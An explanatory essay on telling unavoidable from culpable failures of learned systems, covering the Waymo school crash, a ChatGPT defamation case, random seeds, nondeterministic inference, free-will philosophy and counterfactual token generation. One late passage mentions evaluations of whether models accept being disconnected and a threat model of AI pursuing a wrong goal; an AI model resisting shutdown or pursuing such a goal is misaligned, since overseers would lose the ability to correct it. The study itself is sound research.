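# Telling unavoidable failures from culpable ones when a learned system causes harm

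## The question and the three things it can be about

In January 2026 a driverless taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, after braking from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. Waymo, which operated the taxi, says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

After an accident like this, people ask whether the machine "could have done better", usually because they want to know whether to blame someone. For a learned system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote line by line, that question combines three. Could this run, meaning one execution of a model on one input, have gone better? Could a better model, or a careful person, have done the job without the error? Did the people who made and operated the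 system take reasonable care? Waymo's figure of 14 miles per hour is relevant only to the comparison with a person. A car can brake better than any human driver and still have been going too fast for the street. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days later, and its *ODI Resume* (2026) gives the purpose as finding out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

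### Why the answers can differ

In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint, which it could not open, and asked for a summary. ChatGPT made up a lawsuit that accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), both men re-entered Riehl's inputs word for word the day after the exchange, and the error did not recur. The original run could therefore probably have gone better, though a couple of retries cannot show how often the error would occur. OpenAI's lawyers cited the retries in the company's favour and called the error a "momentary misstep", but a claimant could just as well cite them to show that the system was able to avoid it.

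Neither use of the retries shows whether OpenAI was careless. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up falsehoods about people, the ABA Journal reports. Judge Tracie Cason disagreed in May 2025, finding that OpenAI "exercised reasonable care" through its work on reducing such errors and its repeated warnings to users, as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. The finding rests on limited evidence. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Walters never rebutted OpenAI's expert and that the judge noted he had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. Still, the case shows that a failure in a run can be avoidable without anyone being legally at fault.

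Some errors recur however many times a model is rerun, even though a tool as simple as a calculator would prevent them. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on about 100,000 variants of each of nine school arithmetic problems. On one problem, about 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, on a low reasoning setting, involved the fraction two-sevenths. In one printed example, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated runs before counting a failure, which filters out one-off slips, so the 82% figure describes persistent errors rather than all errors.

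There are also tasks at which every run and every model will fail. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) classes many predictive policing tools as practically impossible systems, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of programs that try to identify criminals from their physical features. A better program would not have got such a task right, but the people who deploy one may still be very much to blame.

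### How a learned model comes by its behaviour

In ordinary programming, a person writes the procedure and the computer follows it. In machine learning, as Hilbert (2026) describes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, people supply data and a goal, and the computer searches for the procedure that best reaches the goal. The language models behind chatbots are first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, in small steps that reduce the prediction error. The result is a file of numbers, with no line about how often to take a given medicine that an engineer could look up and correct. No one can check the model's behaviour on every possible input either, because a single full-length prompt to the now retired GPT-4 could take some 10<sup>640,000</sup> forms, by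 an estimate that Hilbert cites.

People still chose the goal and the training data, wrote the instructions for deployment, and picked the audience, and they either watched what happened afterwards or didn't. Hilbert infers that every output traces back to human choices, which seems right for present-day systems. But tracing a harm to a choice doesn't by itself show that anyone was culpable, because the choice may have been perfectly careful, and Hilbert grants that unforeseeability lowers culpability.

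Chance comes in at two points, and the first is training. Before training starts, a program fills the parameters with random values and shuffles the data, and a number known as the seed fixes these random choices. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model. How different depends on what is measured. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs of small language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes, and reports highly consistent training with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models with different seeds come to agree sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones, and the name of a medicine is likely to be an infrequent word. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed, and the scores spread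 about twice as widely as the error bar usually quoted. Two firms could therefore follow the same recipe with the same care, and only one of them might end up with a model that makes a particular mistake.

Sampling is the other point where chance enters. To answer a question, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A seed governs these draws too. An exact replay uses the same model, input, seed and computing conditions, and produces the same output. A fresh-seed rerun makes new random choices, so the answer may change. This means two customers can type the same words into the same assistant and only one of them get a wrong answer.

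A model's failure rate on an input is the share of reruns with fresh random seeds in which the error occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the "elicitation probability" and finds that for many queries it is below 1% but not zero. Low rates are easy to miss, because if the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *N* reruns all avoid the error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At a rate of 1%, five reruns will miss the error 95% of the time, and even 150 reruns will miss it 22% of the time.

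*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports this happening on a set of 5,694 safety-test prompts. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave no unsafe response to 4,923 of them in five tries each. In a separate batch of 150 tries each, 790 of those 4,923 prompts drew at least one unsafe response. An automated judge labelled the responses and agreed with a human reader on only 80% of a sample of 200, so some of the 790 are presumably the judge's mistakes. The formula leaves no doubt that hidden failures exist, but their number here is uncertain.

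### Errors that no predictor could remove

Statisticians have long split a predictor's expected error into parts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as the sum of squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. Bias is a consistent tendency towards a wrong answer. Variance is the scatter in answers from one run to the next or, in the older literature, from one training to the next. Irreducible noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the input does not fully determine the answer.

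Suppose doctors photograph 100 moles that look identical, and 6 of them are cancerous. A program given only the photographs cannot tell them apart, so the best it can do is call them all harmless and be wrong 6 times. In general, if one of two answers is right with probability *q* given the input, no predictor can be wrong less often than the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. A biopsy would tell the moles apart. The error is therefore irreducible only relative to the information that somebody chose to give the predictor.

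This matters for blame because you can't tell from an error rate alone which kind of error it contains. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe each misdiagnosis as one of the expected 6%. The photographs may not contain enough information for a correct diagnosis, as with the 100 moles. But a better model might reach 99% on the same photographs, in which case "expected" means only that the developers knew the errors would happen. Cooper and colleagues add that which errors count as unavoidable changes over time. Programmers once passed off many software bugs as inevitable, until better tools made the same bugs look like sloppy work.

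### A pharmacy assistant

An invented case lets us compare the tests on the same numbers. A pharmacy chain uses an assistant built on a language model to answer customers' questions. A customer asks how often they can take a medicine, the assistant gives the wrong answer, and the customer follows it and is harmed. The assistant handles 10 million conversations a year, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 100 a year, goes wrong this way. Each error costs $50,000, for a total of $5 million a year.

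The error is reducible if the customer has named the medicine and how often it may be taken doesn't depend on anything the customer left out. If it depends on a kidney condition that the customer never mentioned, for example, no model could have got the answer right from the message alone, though an assistant that first asked about the customer's kidneys might have.

The frequency of 1 in 100,000 is an average over all conversations, so we can't infer the failure rate in this particular conversation from it. The 100 yearly errors might come from 100 conversations in which the model is wrong every time, or equally from 10,000 conversations with a failure rate of 1% each. The chain's losses are the same either way, but in the first case the injured customer had no chance of a correct answer from that model, and in the second the customer was very unlucky not to get one.

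The chain would be unlikely to find the problem by ordinary testing either. A trial of 1,000 typical conversations would turn up no such error 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a frequency of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million random samples, which is a full year of the assistant's traffic. They could cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on inputs where failures cluster, but they were testing arithmetic problems with known answers and a well-defined list of things to vary. Customers' questions about medicines are much less orderly. A buyer comparing models would have the same difficulty. On one of the arithmetic problems, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate failed at rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%, and a buyer with a normal test set would be unlikely to detect that difference.

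If the customer sues, the claim may take several legal forms. Negligence is failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. A product is defective, roughly, when its design, manufacture or warnings leave it unreasonably dangerous. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that, at common law, a strict liability claimant does not have to prove breach of a duty of care, as a negligence claimant must. Claimants can combine these claims, and the National Law Review describes a growing wave of suits over language models that plead strict product liability, negligence and failure to warn together.

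People who agree on every fact about the pharmacy may still disagree about which facts should count. Some would look at other runs of the same model. If it usually answers the same question correctly, they would call this error avoidable, and they would check by rerunning the conversation with new random seeds and counting the correct answers. Others would compare the assistant with something else that could have done its job, such as a rival model or a pharmacist. *Truthful AI* (2021) proposes a test of this kind, which would judge whether an AI system's false statement was negligent by looking at what similar systems say in the same situation, but concedes that the test works poorly where one system dominates the field. A lawyer in a negligence case will care more about human conduct, including what the chain and its supplier knew, what they tested and what a fix would have cost. Still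 others think avoidability should not matter, because the customer is hurt either way and the chain, which profits from the 10 million conversations, can pay for the 100 that go wrong.

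## What "could have done otherwise" means for a deterministic program

If the pharmacy chain's engineers replay the customer's conversation exactly, the assistant gives the same wrong answer every time. In that sense, it could not have done better. But in the same sense, no program with a fixed seed could ever have done anything other than what it did, including when it was right.

Philosophers faced this problem in the debate over free will long before software existed. Daniel Dennett defines determinism as the thesis that at any instant exactly one future is physically possible. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody is free to act otherwise. Compatibilists disagree, and many say that "could have done otherwise" does not refer to what someone could have done under exactly the same conditions.

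### Austin's missed putt

The best-known example comes from a footnote in "Ifs and Cans" (1956) by the British philosopher J. L. Austin. He misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in conditions "as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it if conditions had been different or if he had tried, since he did try. But he adds that "further experiments may confirm my belief that I could have done it".

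In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), Christopher Taylor and Dennett warn that Austin's footnote about the missed putt can mislead readers. A blog summary of their argument, *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), explains that further experiments would have to be more putts, and no later putt takes place in precisely the conditions of the first. If only those conditions counted, the later putts would be no evidence. Yet if Austin holed nine of the next ten, most people would accept that he could have holed the one he missed. They would be treating small differences in wind, grass and muscle as irrelevant to his claim.

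### The two chess programs

Taylor and Dennett make the same point with two chess programs that play each other repeatedly. The games differ because the programs use pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come from a fixed calculation. But if someone restarts the computer, "exactly the same variegated series of games would spin out" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*).

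Suppose a chess program loses a game that it would have saved by castling, a move that shelters the king behind other pieces. Could it have castled? Taylor and Dennett analyse claims about what could have happened using a set *X* of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. Something is possible relative to *X* if it happens in at least one of these worlds, and necessary if it happens in all of them. "Austin could have holed the putt" then means that he holes it in some world in *X*. Likewise, "the program could have castled" means that it castles in some world in *X*.

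The answer depends on which worlds *X* contains. On the narrow reading, *X* contains only worlds identical to the actual one just before the event. If determinism is true, there is only one such world, so "possible", "actual" and "necessary" are equivalent. Since the loser did not castle, it could not have castled. The broad reading also includes worlds that differ in small ways, such as one in which the generator had reached a different number.

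The narrow reading misses the difference between two ways the losing program might have failed to castle. In the first, it began to calculate the consequences of castling, but an unlucky pseudo-random number made it stop a step too soon. With most other numbers, it would have castled. In the second, the programmer forgot to include castling among the moves, so the program would not have castled with any number. On the narrow reading, the program could not have castled in either case, but on the broad reading it could have in the first. This requires no break in determinism, because the alternative games are as deterministic as the original.

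*X* can also be too wide. Taylor and Dennett imagine that Austin is a hopeless golfer. If *X* includes worlds where he has had years of lessons, "he could have holed it" is true, but that isn't what anyone meant. The equivalent for the chess program would be to count games in which somebody had rewritten its code.

Genuine randomness would make little difference here. Information Philosopher objects that a chess computer connected to a quantum source would not repeat its games after a restart, and that nobody could predict the sequence, as they could with a pseudo-random one. This is true and matters for encryption, but a program that castles on nine out of ten of the random numbers it draws is equally good at chess whether the numbers come from a formula or a Geiger counter.

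### Why anyone asks

Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that when we ask whether someone could have done otherwise, we usually want to know whether the failure will happen again and what we should change. Exactly the same circumstances will never recur, so we need to know how the person, or the program, will behave in similar ones.

On the narrow reading, all 100 of the pharmacy's yearly errors were unavoidable, whether they come from 100 conversations that always go wrong or from 10,000 that go wrong 1% of the time. Suppose the chain now runs each conversation three times and sends the majority answer. If the runs are independent, a 1% failure rate falls to about 0.03%, so the 10,000 conversations produce about 3 errors a year instead of 100. The 100 conversations that always go wrong still produce 100 errors.

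Software is unusual because we can carry out the narrow test on it. An engineer can often replay a run exactly, whereas nobody can put a golfer's nerves and every blade of grass back as they were. Replaying a run is useful for checking a log or tracing a bug, but it doesn't show how good the program is, because a deterministic program will repeat its behavior exactly whether it is good or bad.

### "Could" inside a decision procedure

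Another account starts from what a program does while it is choosing. Boylston Chess Club's *Chess, Artificial Intelligence and Free Will?* (2005) quotes the AI researcher David McAllester, who compares a person still deciding between two options with a chess computer still calculating its move. He sees no difference between the two situations, although the computer's move is already determined.

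In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains "could" using a simple planning program that has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. The program collects every state it can get to by some series of actions and labels each one "reachable". If the goal is among them, it has a plan. It has to treat all of its available actions as open, since otherwise it would have nothing to search through. It works out what would follow if it took action A, does the same for action B, and then picks the one that ranks higher. Only one of those actions will happen, but the program can't find out which without first calculating what would follow from the others.

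On this account, "I could do A" means roughly that I would reach the result of A if I chose A. This can be true even if it is physically impossible that I will choose A. Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who could jump off a cliff, in that nothing would stop him if he wanted to, but who never will because of how his mind works. He distinguishes this from the "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which means only that a heart attack has some probability, not that I could have one whenever I liked.

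Yudkowsky's sense of "could" explains why a deterministic chooser has to consider options, but it is much less helpful for sorting failures. A weak chess program might list castling as a legal move but rank it last in the current position and every similar one. In Yudkowsky's sense it could have castled, because it would have if its procedure had ranked castling first. On Taylor and Dennett's broad reading it could not, because it castles in none of the nearby games. After an accident we generally want Taylor and Dennett's answer, because the fact that a better output was available doesn't address the complaint. For example, the correct words are always among an AI pharmacy assistant's possible outputs, and the customer is complaining that it didn't produce them.

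### Steward's objection

In *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006), a reply to Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Helen Steward attacks the move from "could have gone otherwise" to "was not inevitable". She concentrates on Dennett's use of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule, so the starting pattern determines everything that follows. Some patterns move across the grid, others destroy them, and enthusiasts design patterns that dodge or repair damage. Dennett argues that such patterns avoid harms, that anything that is avoided must be avoidable, and that a deterministic world therefore contains things that are not inevitable.

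Steward replies that incompatibilists can agree that harms that never happened were not inevitable, because they claim only that everything that does happen is inevitable. So Dennett needs the stronger claim that the avoided harms could have happened, and that what actually happened was therefore not inevitable. This is true only if "could" has its broad reading. But "inevitable" means roughly that nothing else could have happened, so it must also have a narrow and a broad reading, and the actual course of events was inevitable in the narrow sense but not the broad one. Dennett tries to rule out the narrow sense by pointing out that "inevitable" comes from "unavoidable" and asking who is doing the avoiding. Steward answers that a word's meaning can change from its origin, as with "impossible", which comes from a verb meaning "to be able" but is also used where nobody is trying to do anything.

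She objects that determinism worries us because we want to know whether we could have acted differently in the actual situation, and we learn nothing about that from being told what would have happened in a slightly different one. The injured customer might raise the same objection if told that the assistant would have answered correctly with another seed, since the seed it had was part of the actual situation.

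I think Steward is right that the narrow sense is perfectly intelligible, and Dennett comes close to granting it.

In *Natural Freedom*, a reply to critics of *Freedom Evolves*, Daniel Dennett says that he and Christopher Taylor sidestep the basic argument for incompatibilism rather than refute it. He agrees that some definable kinds of free will are incompatible with determinism, but asks whether they matter. This kind of freedom doesn't matter for sorting failures, because every output of a program with a fixed seed is inevitable in the narrow sense of being determined. Calling an error inevitable in that sense therefore doesn't distinguish a freak error from a built-in one.

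*Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* gives another reason to doubt that we want the narrow sense even for people. If someone's character, reasons and circumstances were all exactly the same and they still acted differently, nothing about the person could explain the difference, so it is hard to see why it should bear on their responsibility. Similarly, if an engineer repeated a run with the same model, input and seed and got a different answer, they would suspect the hardware or some computing condition they had failed to control, rather than credit the model with more skill.

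### Who decides what may vary?

The broad reading also has a problem, because the answer seems to depend on what we choose to vary. Suppose the assistant gets the customer's message wrong under every seed, but gets it right if the customer spells out the medicine's full name. Then the assistant could have done better only if we let the wording vary as well as the seed, and a lawyer for either side could pick the set of variations that suits the client.

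Taylor and Dennett admit that logic alone can't settle what belongs in *X*, and they adjust the set to suit the sentence. Take their example "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started". A world in which a wire fails and nothing happens is more like ours than a world devastated by war, so the sentence would be false if *X* contained only the most similar worlds. Taylor and Dennett therefore require *X* to include worlds with a nuclear war, and discourage including worlds where a wire happens to fail. They accept that their notion of similarity is vague, and say that all thinking about what might have been is vague in this way.

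The best reply is that different sets suit different questions. To find out whether this model was able to answer this message, we should hold both fixed and vary the seed. To find out whether the customer could have got a correct answer by asking differently, we should vary the wording. To find out what the chain might have done, we should vary the model's instructions. Stating the question removes much of the freedom to choose a set, but people can still disagree about how much rewording counts as a small change. Crash investigators have a similar problem when they decide how far back to rewind events before asking what a careful driver would have done.

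### Ability or luck?

Even with *X* settled, one success in a nearby run proves very little. If an assistant knows nothing about a medicine and picks at random among four possible intervals between doses, ten reruns with fresh seeds will include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. A correct answer almost always has some chance of appearing, unless the operator cuts off unlikely tokens. If "could" requires only one success in *X*, then practically every error was avoidable.

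Steward argues that how often an agent would succeed, which is what failure rates measure for a program, doesn't establish whether it is able to succeed. If Austin holes the putt in most nearby worlds, then he very likely would have holed it, which is a different claim from saying that he could have. In her example, a duck's quack puts Austin off, but the quack is also what made him want to try the putt. Without the duck he could have holed it, but he probably wouldn't have, because he wouldn't have tried. Similarly, an assistant instructed to refuse questions about doses will rarely give the right answer, even if it is able to.

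A system can also succeed often without having the ability. An assistant that answers "every eight hours" for every medicine will be right in every rerun if the customer happens to ask about one that people take every eight hours. We have to ask about other medicines as well to find out that it lacks the ability.

Steward adds that it doesn't help to look at nearby worlds and ask what Austin *could* have done in them, because we would need still more worlds to answer that. She proposes instead that "could" describes the actual world. In her view, Austin had an ability, on that day and with that putt, that made him likely to succeed if he tried, and he had it even though he tried and missed. She therefore thinks Austin's original claim was correct, including the phrase "conditions as they precisely were".

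Steward does not offer this as a defence of determinism. She thinks our everyday claims about what could have happened are true and that determinism, as Dennett defines it, conflicts with them. She also allows that the Game of Life may contain no alternative possibilities at all, and a program with a fixed seed looks much like the Game of Life. But the pharmacy assistant, unlike a whole universe, is a device that receives messages and seeds from outside, and we can ascribe a capacity to it as we do to a steamship that is doing 20 knots and can do 25. Taylor and Dennett's account suggests that such a capacity is just a pattern of success across nearby cases, while Steward thinks the capacity explains the pattern. This disagreement makes little difference to an investigator, because on either view the evidence is a good record over many runs and many related questions in which the program was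 trying to answer.

### From ability to blame

Taylor and Dennett also want to show that people in a deterministic world can deserve credit and blame for what they cause. If determinism is true, the state of the universe just after the big bang was enough to bring about President Kennedy's assassination. But Kennedy might have been shot even if that state had been slightly different, so they think Oswald's pulling the trigger is a much better candidate for the cause. The same reasoning applies to the assistant. If it errs under 1% of seeds, the seed made a difference to the customer. If it errs under all of them, we should look for the cause in the model or its instructions.

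An agent can cause harm without being at fault. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List uses the example of a sleepwalker who causes an injury to show what judges look for besides causation. List's three conditions for free will are that an agent acts on something like beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and desires. He draws on Taylor and Dennett's broad reading to argue that a deterministic AI system could have alternatives. But that meets only one of the three conditions, and free will is usually considered necessary but not sufficient for responsibility.

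Dennett has doubted that acting freely requires being able to do otherwise. When Martin Luther refused to take back his criticisms of the Church, he supposedly said that he could do no other, and Dennett points out that we still treat the refusal as Luther's own free act. List thinks Luther could have recanted but was not prepared to abandon his values. Whichever of them is right, we can't tell whether someone is to blame just from whether they could have done otherwise.

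The gap between ability and blame is easier to see in a human pharmacist. Suppose she answers a question about a medicine correctly 99 times in 100 and gets it wrong once. She had the ability to answer correctly, but whether she deserves blame depends on whether she was chatting to a friend or was in the fourteenth hour of a shift her employer had forced on her. A colleague who never learned about the medicine lacks that ability, but he may deserve more blame than she does because he answered when he should have looked it up.

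## Rerunning the same model with fresh random seeds

An engineer can ask the assistant the same question hundreds of times in an afternoon without it remembering its earlier answers, whereas the human pharmacist can't be returned to the fourteenth hour of the same shift and asked again with no memory of the first answer.

Reruns change only the random draws and keep the model, its instructions and the customer's message the same. Their main advantage is that the two sides don't have to agree on which rival model or hypothetical pharmacist would make a fair comparison. Either side's expert can repeat them. Reruns also measure the failure rate on that message, which the pharmacy chain can use to judge whether a majority vote across several runs would help or whether the model or its instructions need to change.

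### Three kinds of rerun

People use the word "rerun" for procedures that answer different questions.

Rerunning the model with fresh random seeds measures how often it fails, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether the same model would have done better on another try. An exact replay is useful for checking the log.

A same-noise rerun keeps the original random draws and changes something else, such as the assistant's instructions. It is meant to show what would have happened to this customer if the chain had acted differently.

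### Why exact replay often fails

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each token. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the seed plays no role. The same prompt should then always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

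The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch. The fastest order of addition depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is ranked higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

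Many engineers had attributed the varying outputs to processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. He argues that this explanation is wrong when a language model is running normally, because a server that receives exactly the same batch of requests will return the same outputs. The outputs look random only to a single user, who can't see the other requests.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The fix makes the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the faster of two fixed versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors, like batch size, can change the responses. The problem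 is worst for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain.

If the pharmacy's engineers replay the conversation with the recorded seed and get a correct answer, that doesn't prove the log is wrong or the customer is lying. The customer's answer may have depended on how many other people were using the assistant at that moment, because server load can affect rounding. Fresh-seed reruns are much less affected, since rounding adds only a little randomness to a procedure that is already random. They have to use the same temperature as the live assistant, because an engineer who chooses temperature zero for seeming more scientific is measuring a different system.

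### Keeping the noise and changing the input

Suppose the customer's lawyer argues that the chain should have instructed the assistant to consult the medicine's leaflet before answering. The engineers can add that instruction, rerun the message many times and report the new failure rate. That rate applies to future customers, but because the reruns use fresh random seeds, it doesn't show whether this customer would have received the right answer.

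Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. In an intervention, we change a system and can then draw new outputs that have no connection to any earlier one. A counterfactual is what a particular past output would have been if the system had been different at the time.

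To get at the counterfactual, we have to separate the luck in a run from the model's probabilities. The Gumbel-max construction does this by giving every possible token *t* a score and choosing the token with the highest:

chosen token = argmax<sub>*t*</sub> (log *p<sub>t</sub>* + *u<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the model assigns to the token, and *u<sub>t</sub>* is a random number that the program draws separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. This distribution ensures that each token is chosen with probability exactly *p<sub>t</sub>*, so the outputs are statistically the same as those of ordinary sampling. But all the randomness is now in the numbers *u<sub>t</sub>*, which the program can save and reuse.

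*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tokens, A and B. The model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the program picks A. A change to the input then moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. With the same noise, the program must pick A again. It originally picked A because the difference in noise between the tokens, *u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>, was greater than log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. After the change, the difference only has to be greater than log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. A rerun with a fresh seed after the same change would pick B 30% of the time.

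If A is the correct dosing interval and B is the wrong one, the new instruction reduces the next customer's chance of a wrong answer from 40% to 30%. It probably would not have prevented the wrong answer our customer got. Every draw that still leads to B also led to B before the change, so our customer would still have got B with a probability of 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If the program kept the noise, the engineers can find out which answer the customer would have got.

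Storing only the seed isn't enough for this, because if the edited text is longer or shorter than the original, the random numbers no longer line up with the same words. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes very little memory. In their illustration, a model says that its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". If they change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with new random draws, it thanks the user and asks a question. With the original draws, it continues that purple is "the color of lavender", which has the same structure as the first answer. If nobody stored anything, Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from the output to the draws that could have produced it. Many different draws could have, so they get a set of likely answers rather than one.

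The counterfactual depends on how the program turns probabilities into a choice, a weakness that no amount of data can fix. Instead of using Gumbel-max, a program can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. Suppose the assistant can answer "every four hours", "every six" or "every eight", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a new instruction changes these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the random point is 0.25, the assistant answers "six" before the change and "four" after it. Under Gumbel-max, a run that produced "six" would produce it again, because the probability of "six" has risen by a larger factor than any other. In the long run, each answer comes up as often under one method as under the other, so an investigator can't tell them apart by rerunning the model with fresh seeds. An investigator should use the method the assistant used. If nobody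 knows which it was, the investigator has to assume one. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their assumption largely by precedent, citing a 1927 theory of human choice with the same structure.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that reusing noise always favours the token that appeared the first time, even if its meaning has changed. In their example, a program playing an adventure game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In an altered scene with a lion, option 2 means facing the lion. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely, although a player that hid from the bear would presumably be careful with the lion too. The same problem could arise in the pharmacy if an edited instruction makes the assistant give tablets per day instead of hours between doses. The noise that produced "every 4 hours" could then favour "4 tablets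 a day", because the "4" may be the same token in both.

Their alternative is to classify each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, work out the counterfactual at that level, and then find an action that fits. This needs only samples of the model's output, so an outside expert could do it. In their tests on a text-based game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved meaning better than reusing noise token by token. But somebody has to choose the categories, and in a lawsuit the two sides would choose different ones. The choice is fairly easy for a question with a short list of possible answers, like a dosing interval, but it might not be for a long conversation.

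### How much of the error is chance?

A failure rate describes one message. To describe a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues use the split of error into squared bias and variance, assuming that none of the error is irreducible. They define error-incoherence as

error-incoherence = (sum of the variance over all questions) / (sum of the total error over all questions)

Hägele and colleagues score how much of a model's error comes from random variation between runs. The score is 0 if the errors are completely consistent and 1 if they come entirely from that variation. To measure it, they keep one trained model and vary its input and sampling, much as an accident investigator would.

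When there are only two possible answers and the split uses squared error, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed run, picked at random and rerun once with a fresh seed, comes out right. If the model gives the wrong answer with failure rate *p*, the total error is 2*p*, the squared bias is 2*p*<sup>2</sup> and the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the summed variance by the summed total error gives this chance. For the pharmacy, it is 0 if the 100 yearly errors come from 100 conversations that always go wrong, and 0.99 if they come from 10,000 conversations that each go wrong 1% of the time.

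This reading does not hold when there are more possible answers. An assistant that always picks one of three wrong intervals, each with equal probability, has a squared bias of 4/3 and a variance of 2/3. Its error-incoherence is one third, though no rerun will be correct. So a lawyer who calls an error "incoherent" has not shown that the model could have avoided it.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on repairing real software and on questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they placed ten different sets of worked examples before each question and took three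 samples with each set. Some of the variance on these questions therefore comes from changing the examples, so the measured variance is higher than changing only the seed would produce.

The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning. When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, the share of error due to variance was highest for the questions with the longest reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared runs on the same question that had more reasoning than the median with those that had less. The longer runs were markedly more incoherent even though their accuracy was about the same, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a run that has already gone off course may take longer to finish. A larger reasoning budget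 slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model but Sonnet 4.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call that last trend noisy.

They also tested ensembling, or combining several answers to the same question. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, and the bias didn't change. The pharmacy's majority vote works for the same reason. Combining answers is practical for an assistant that only answers questions, but an AI agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment usually can't go back and average three attempts.

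Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They may be right about the pattern of errors, but that pattern doesn't excuse the errors. Courts have long held factory owners responsible for accidents that nobody intended and that happened only occasionally.

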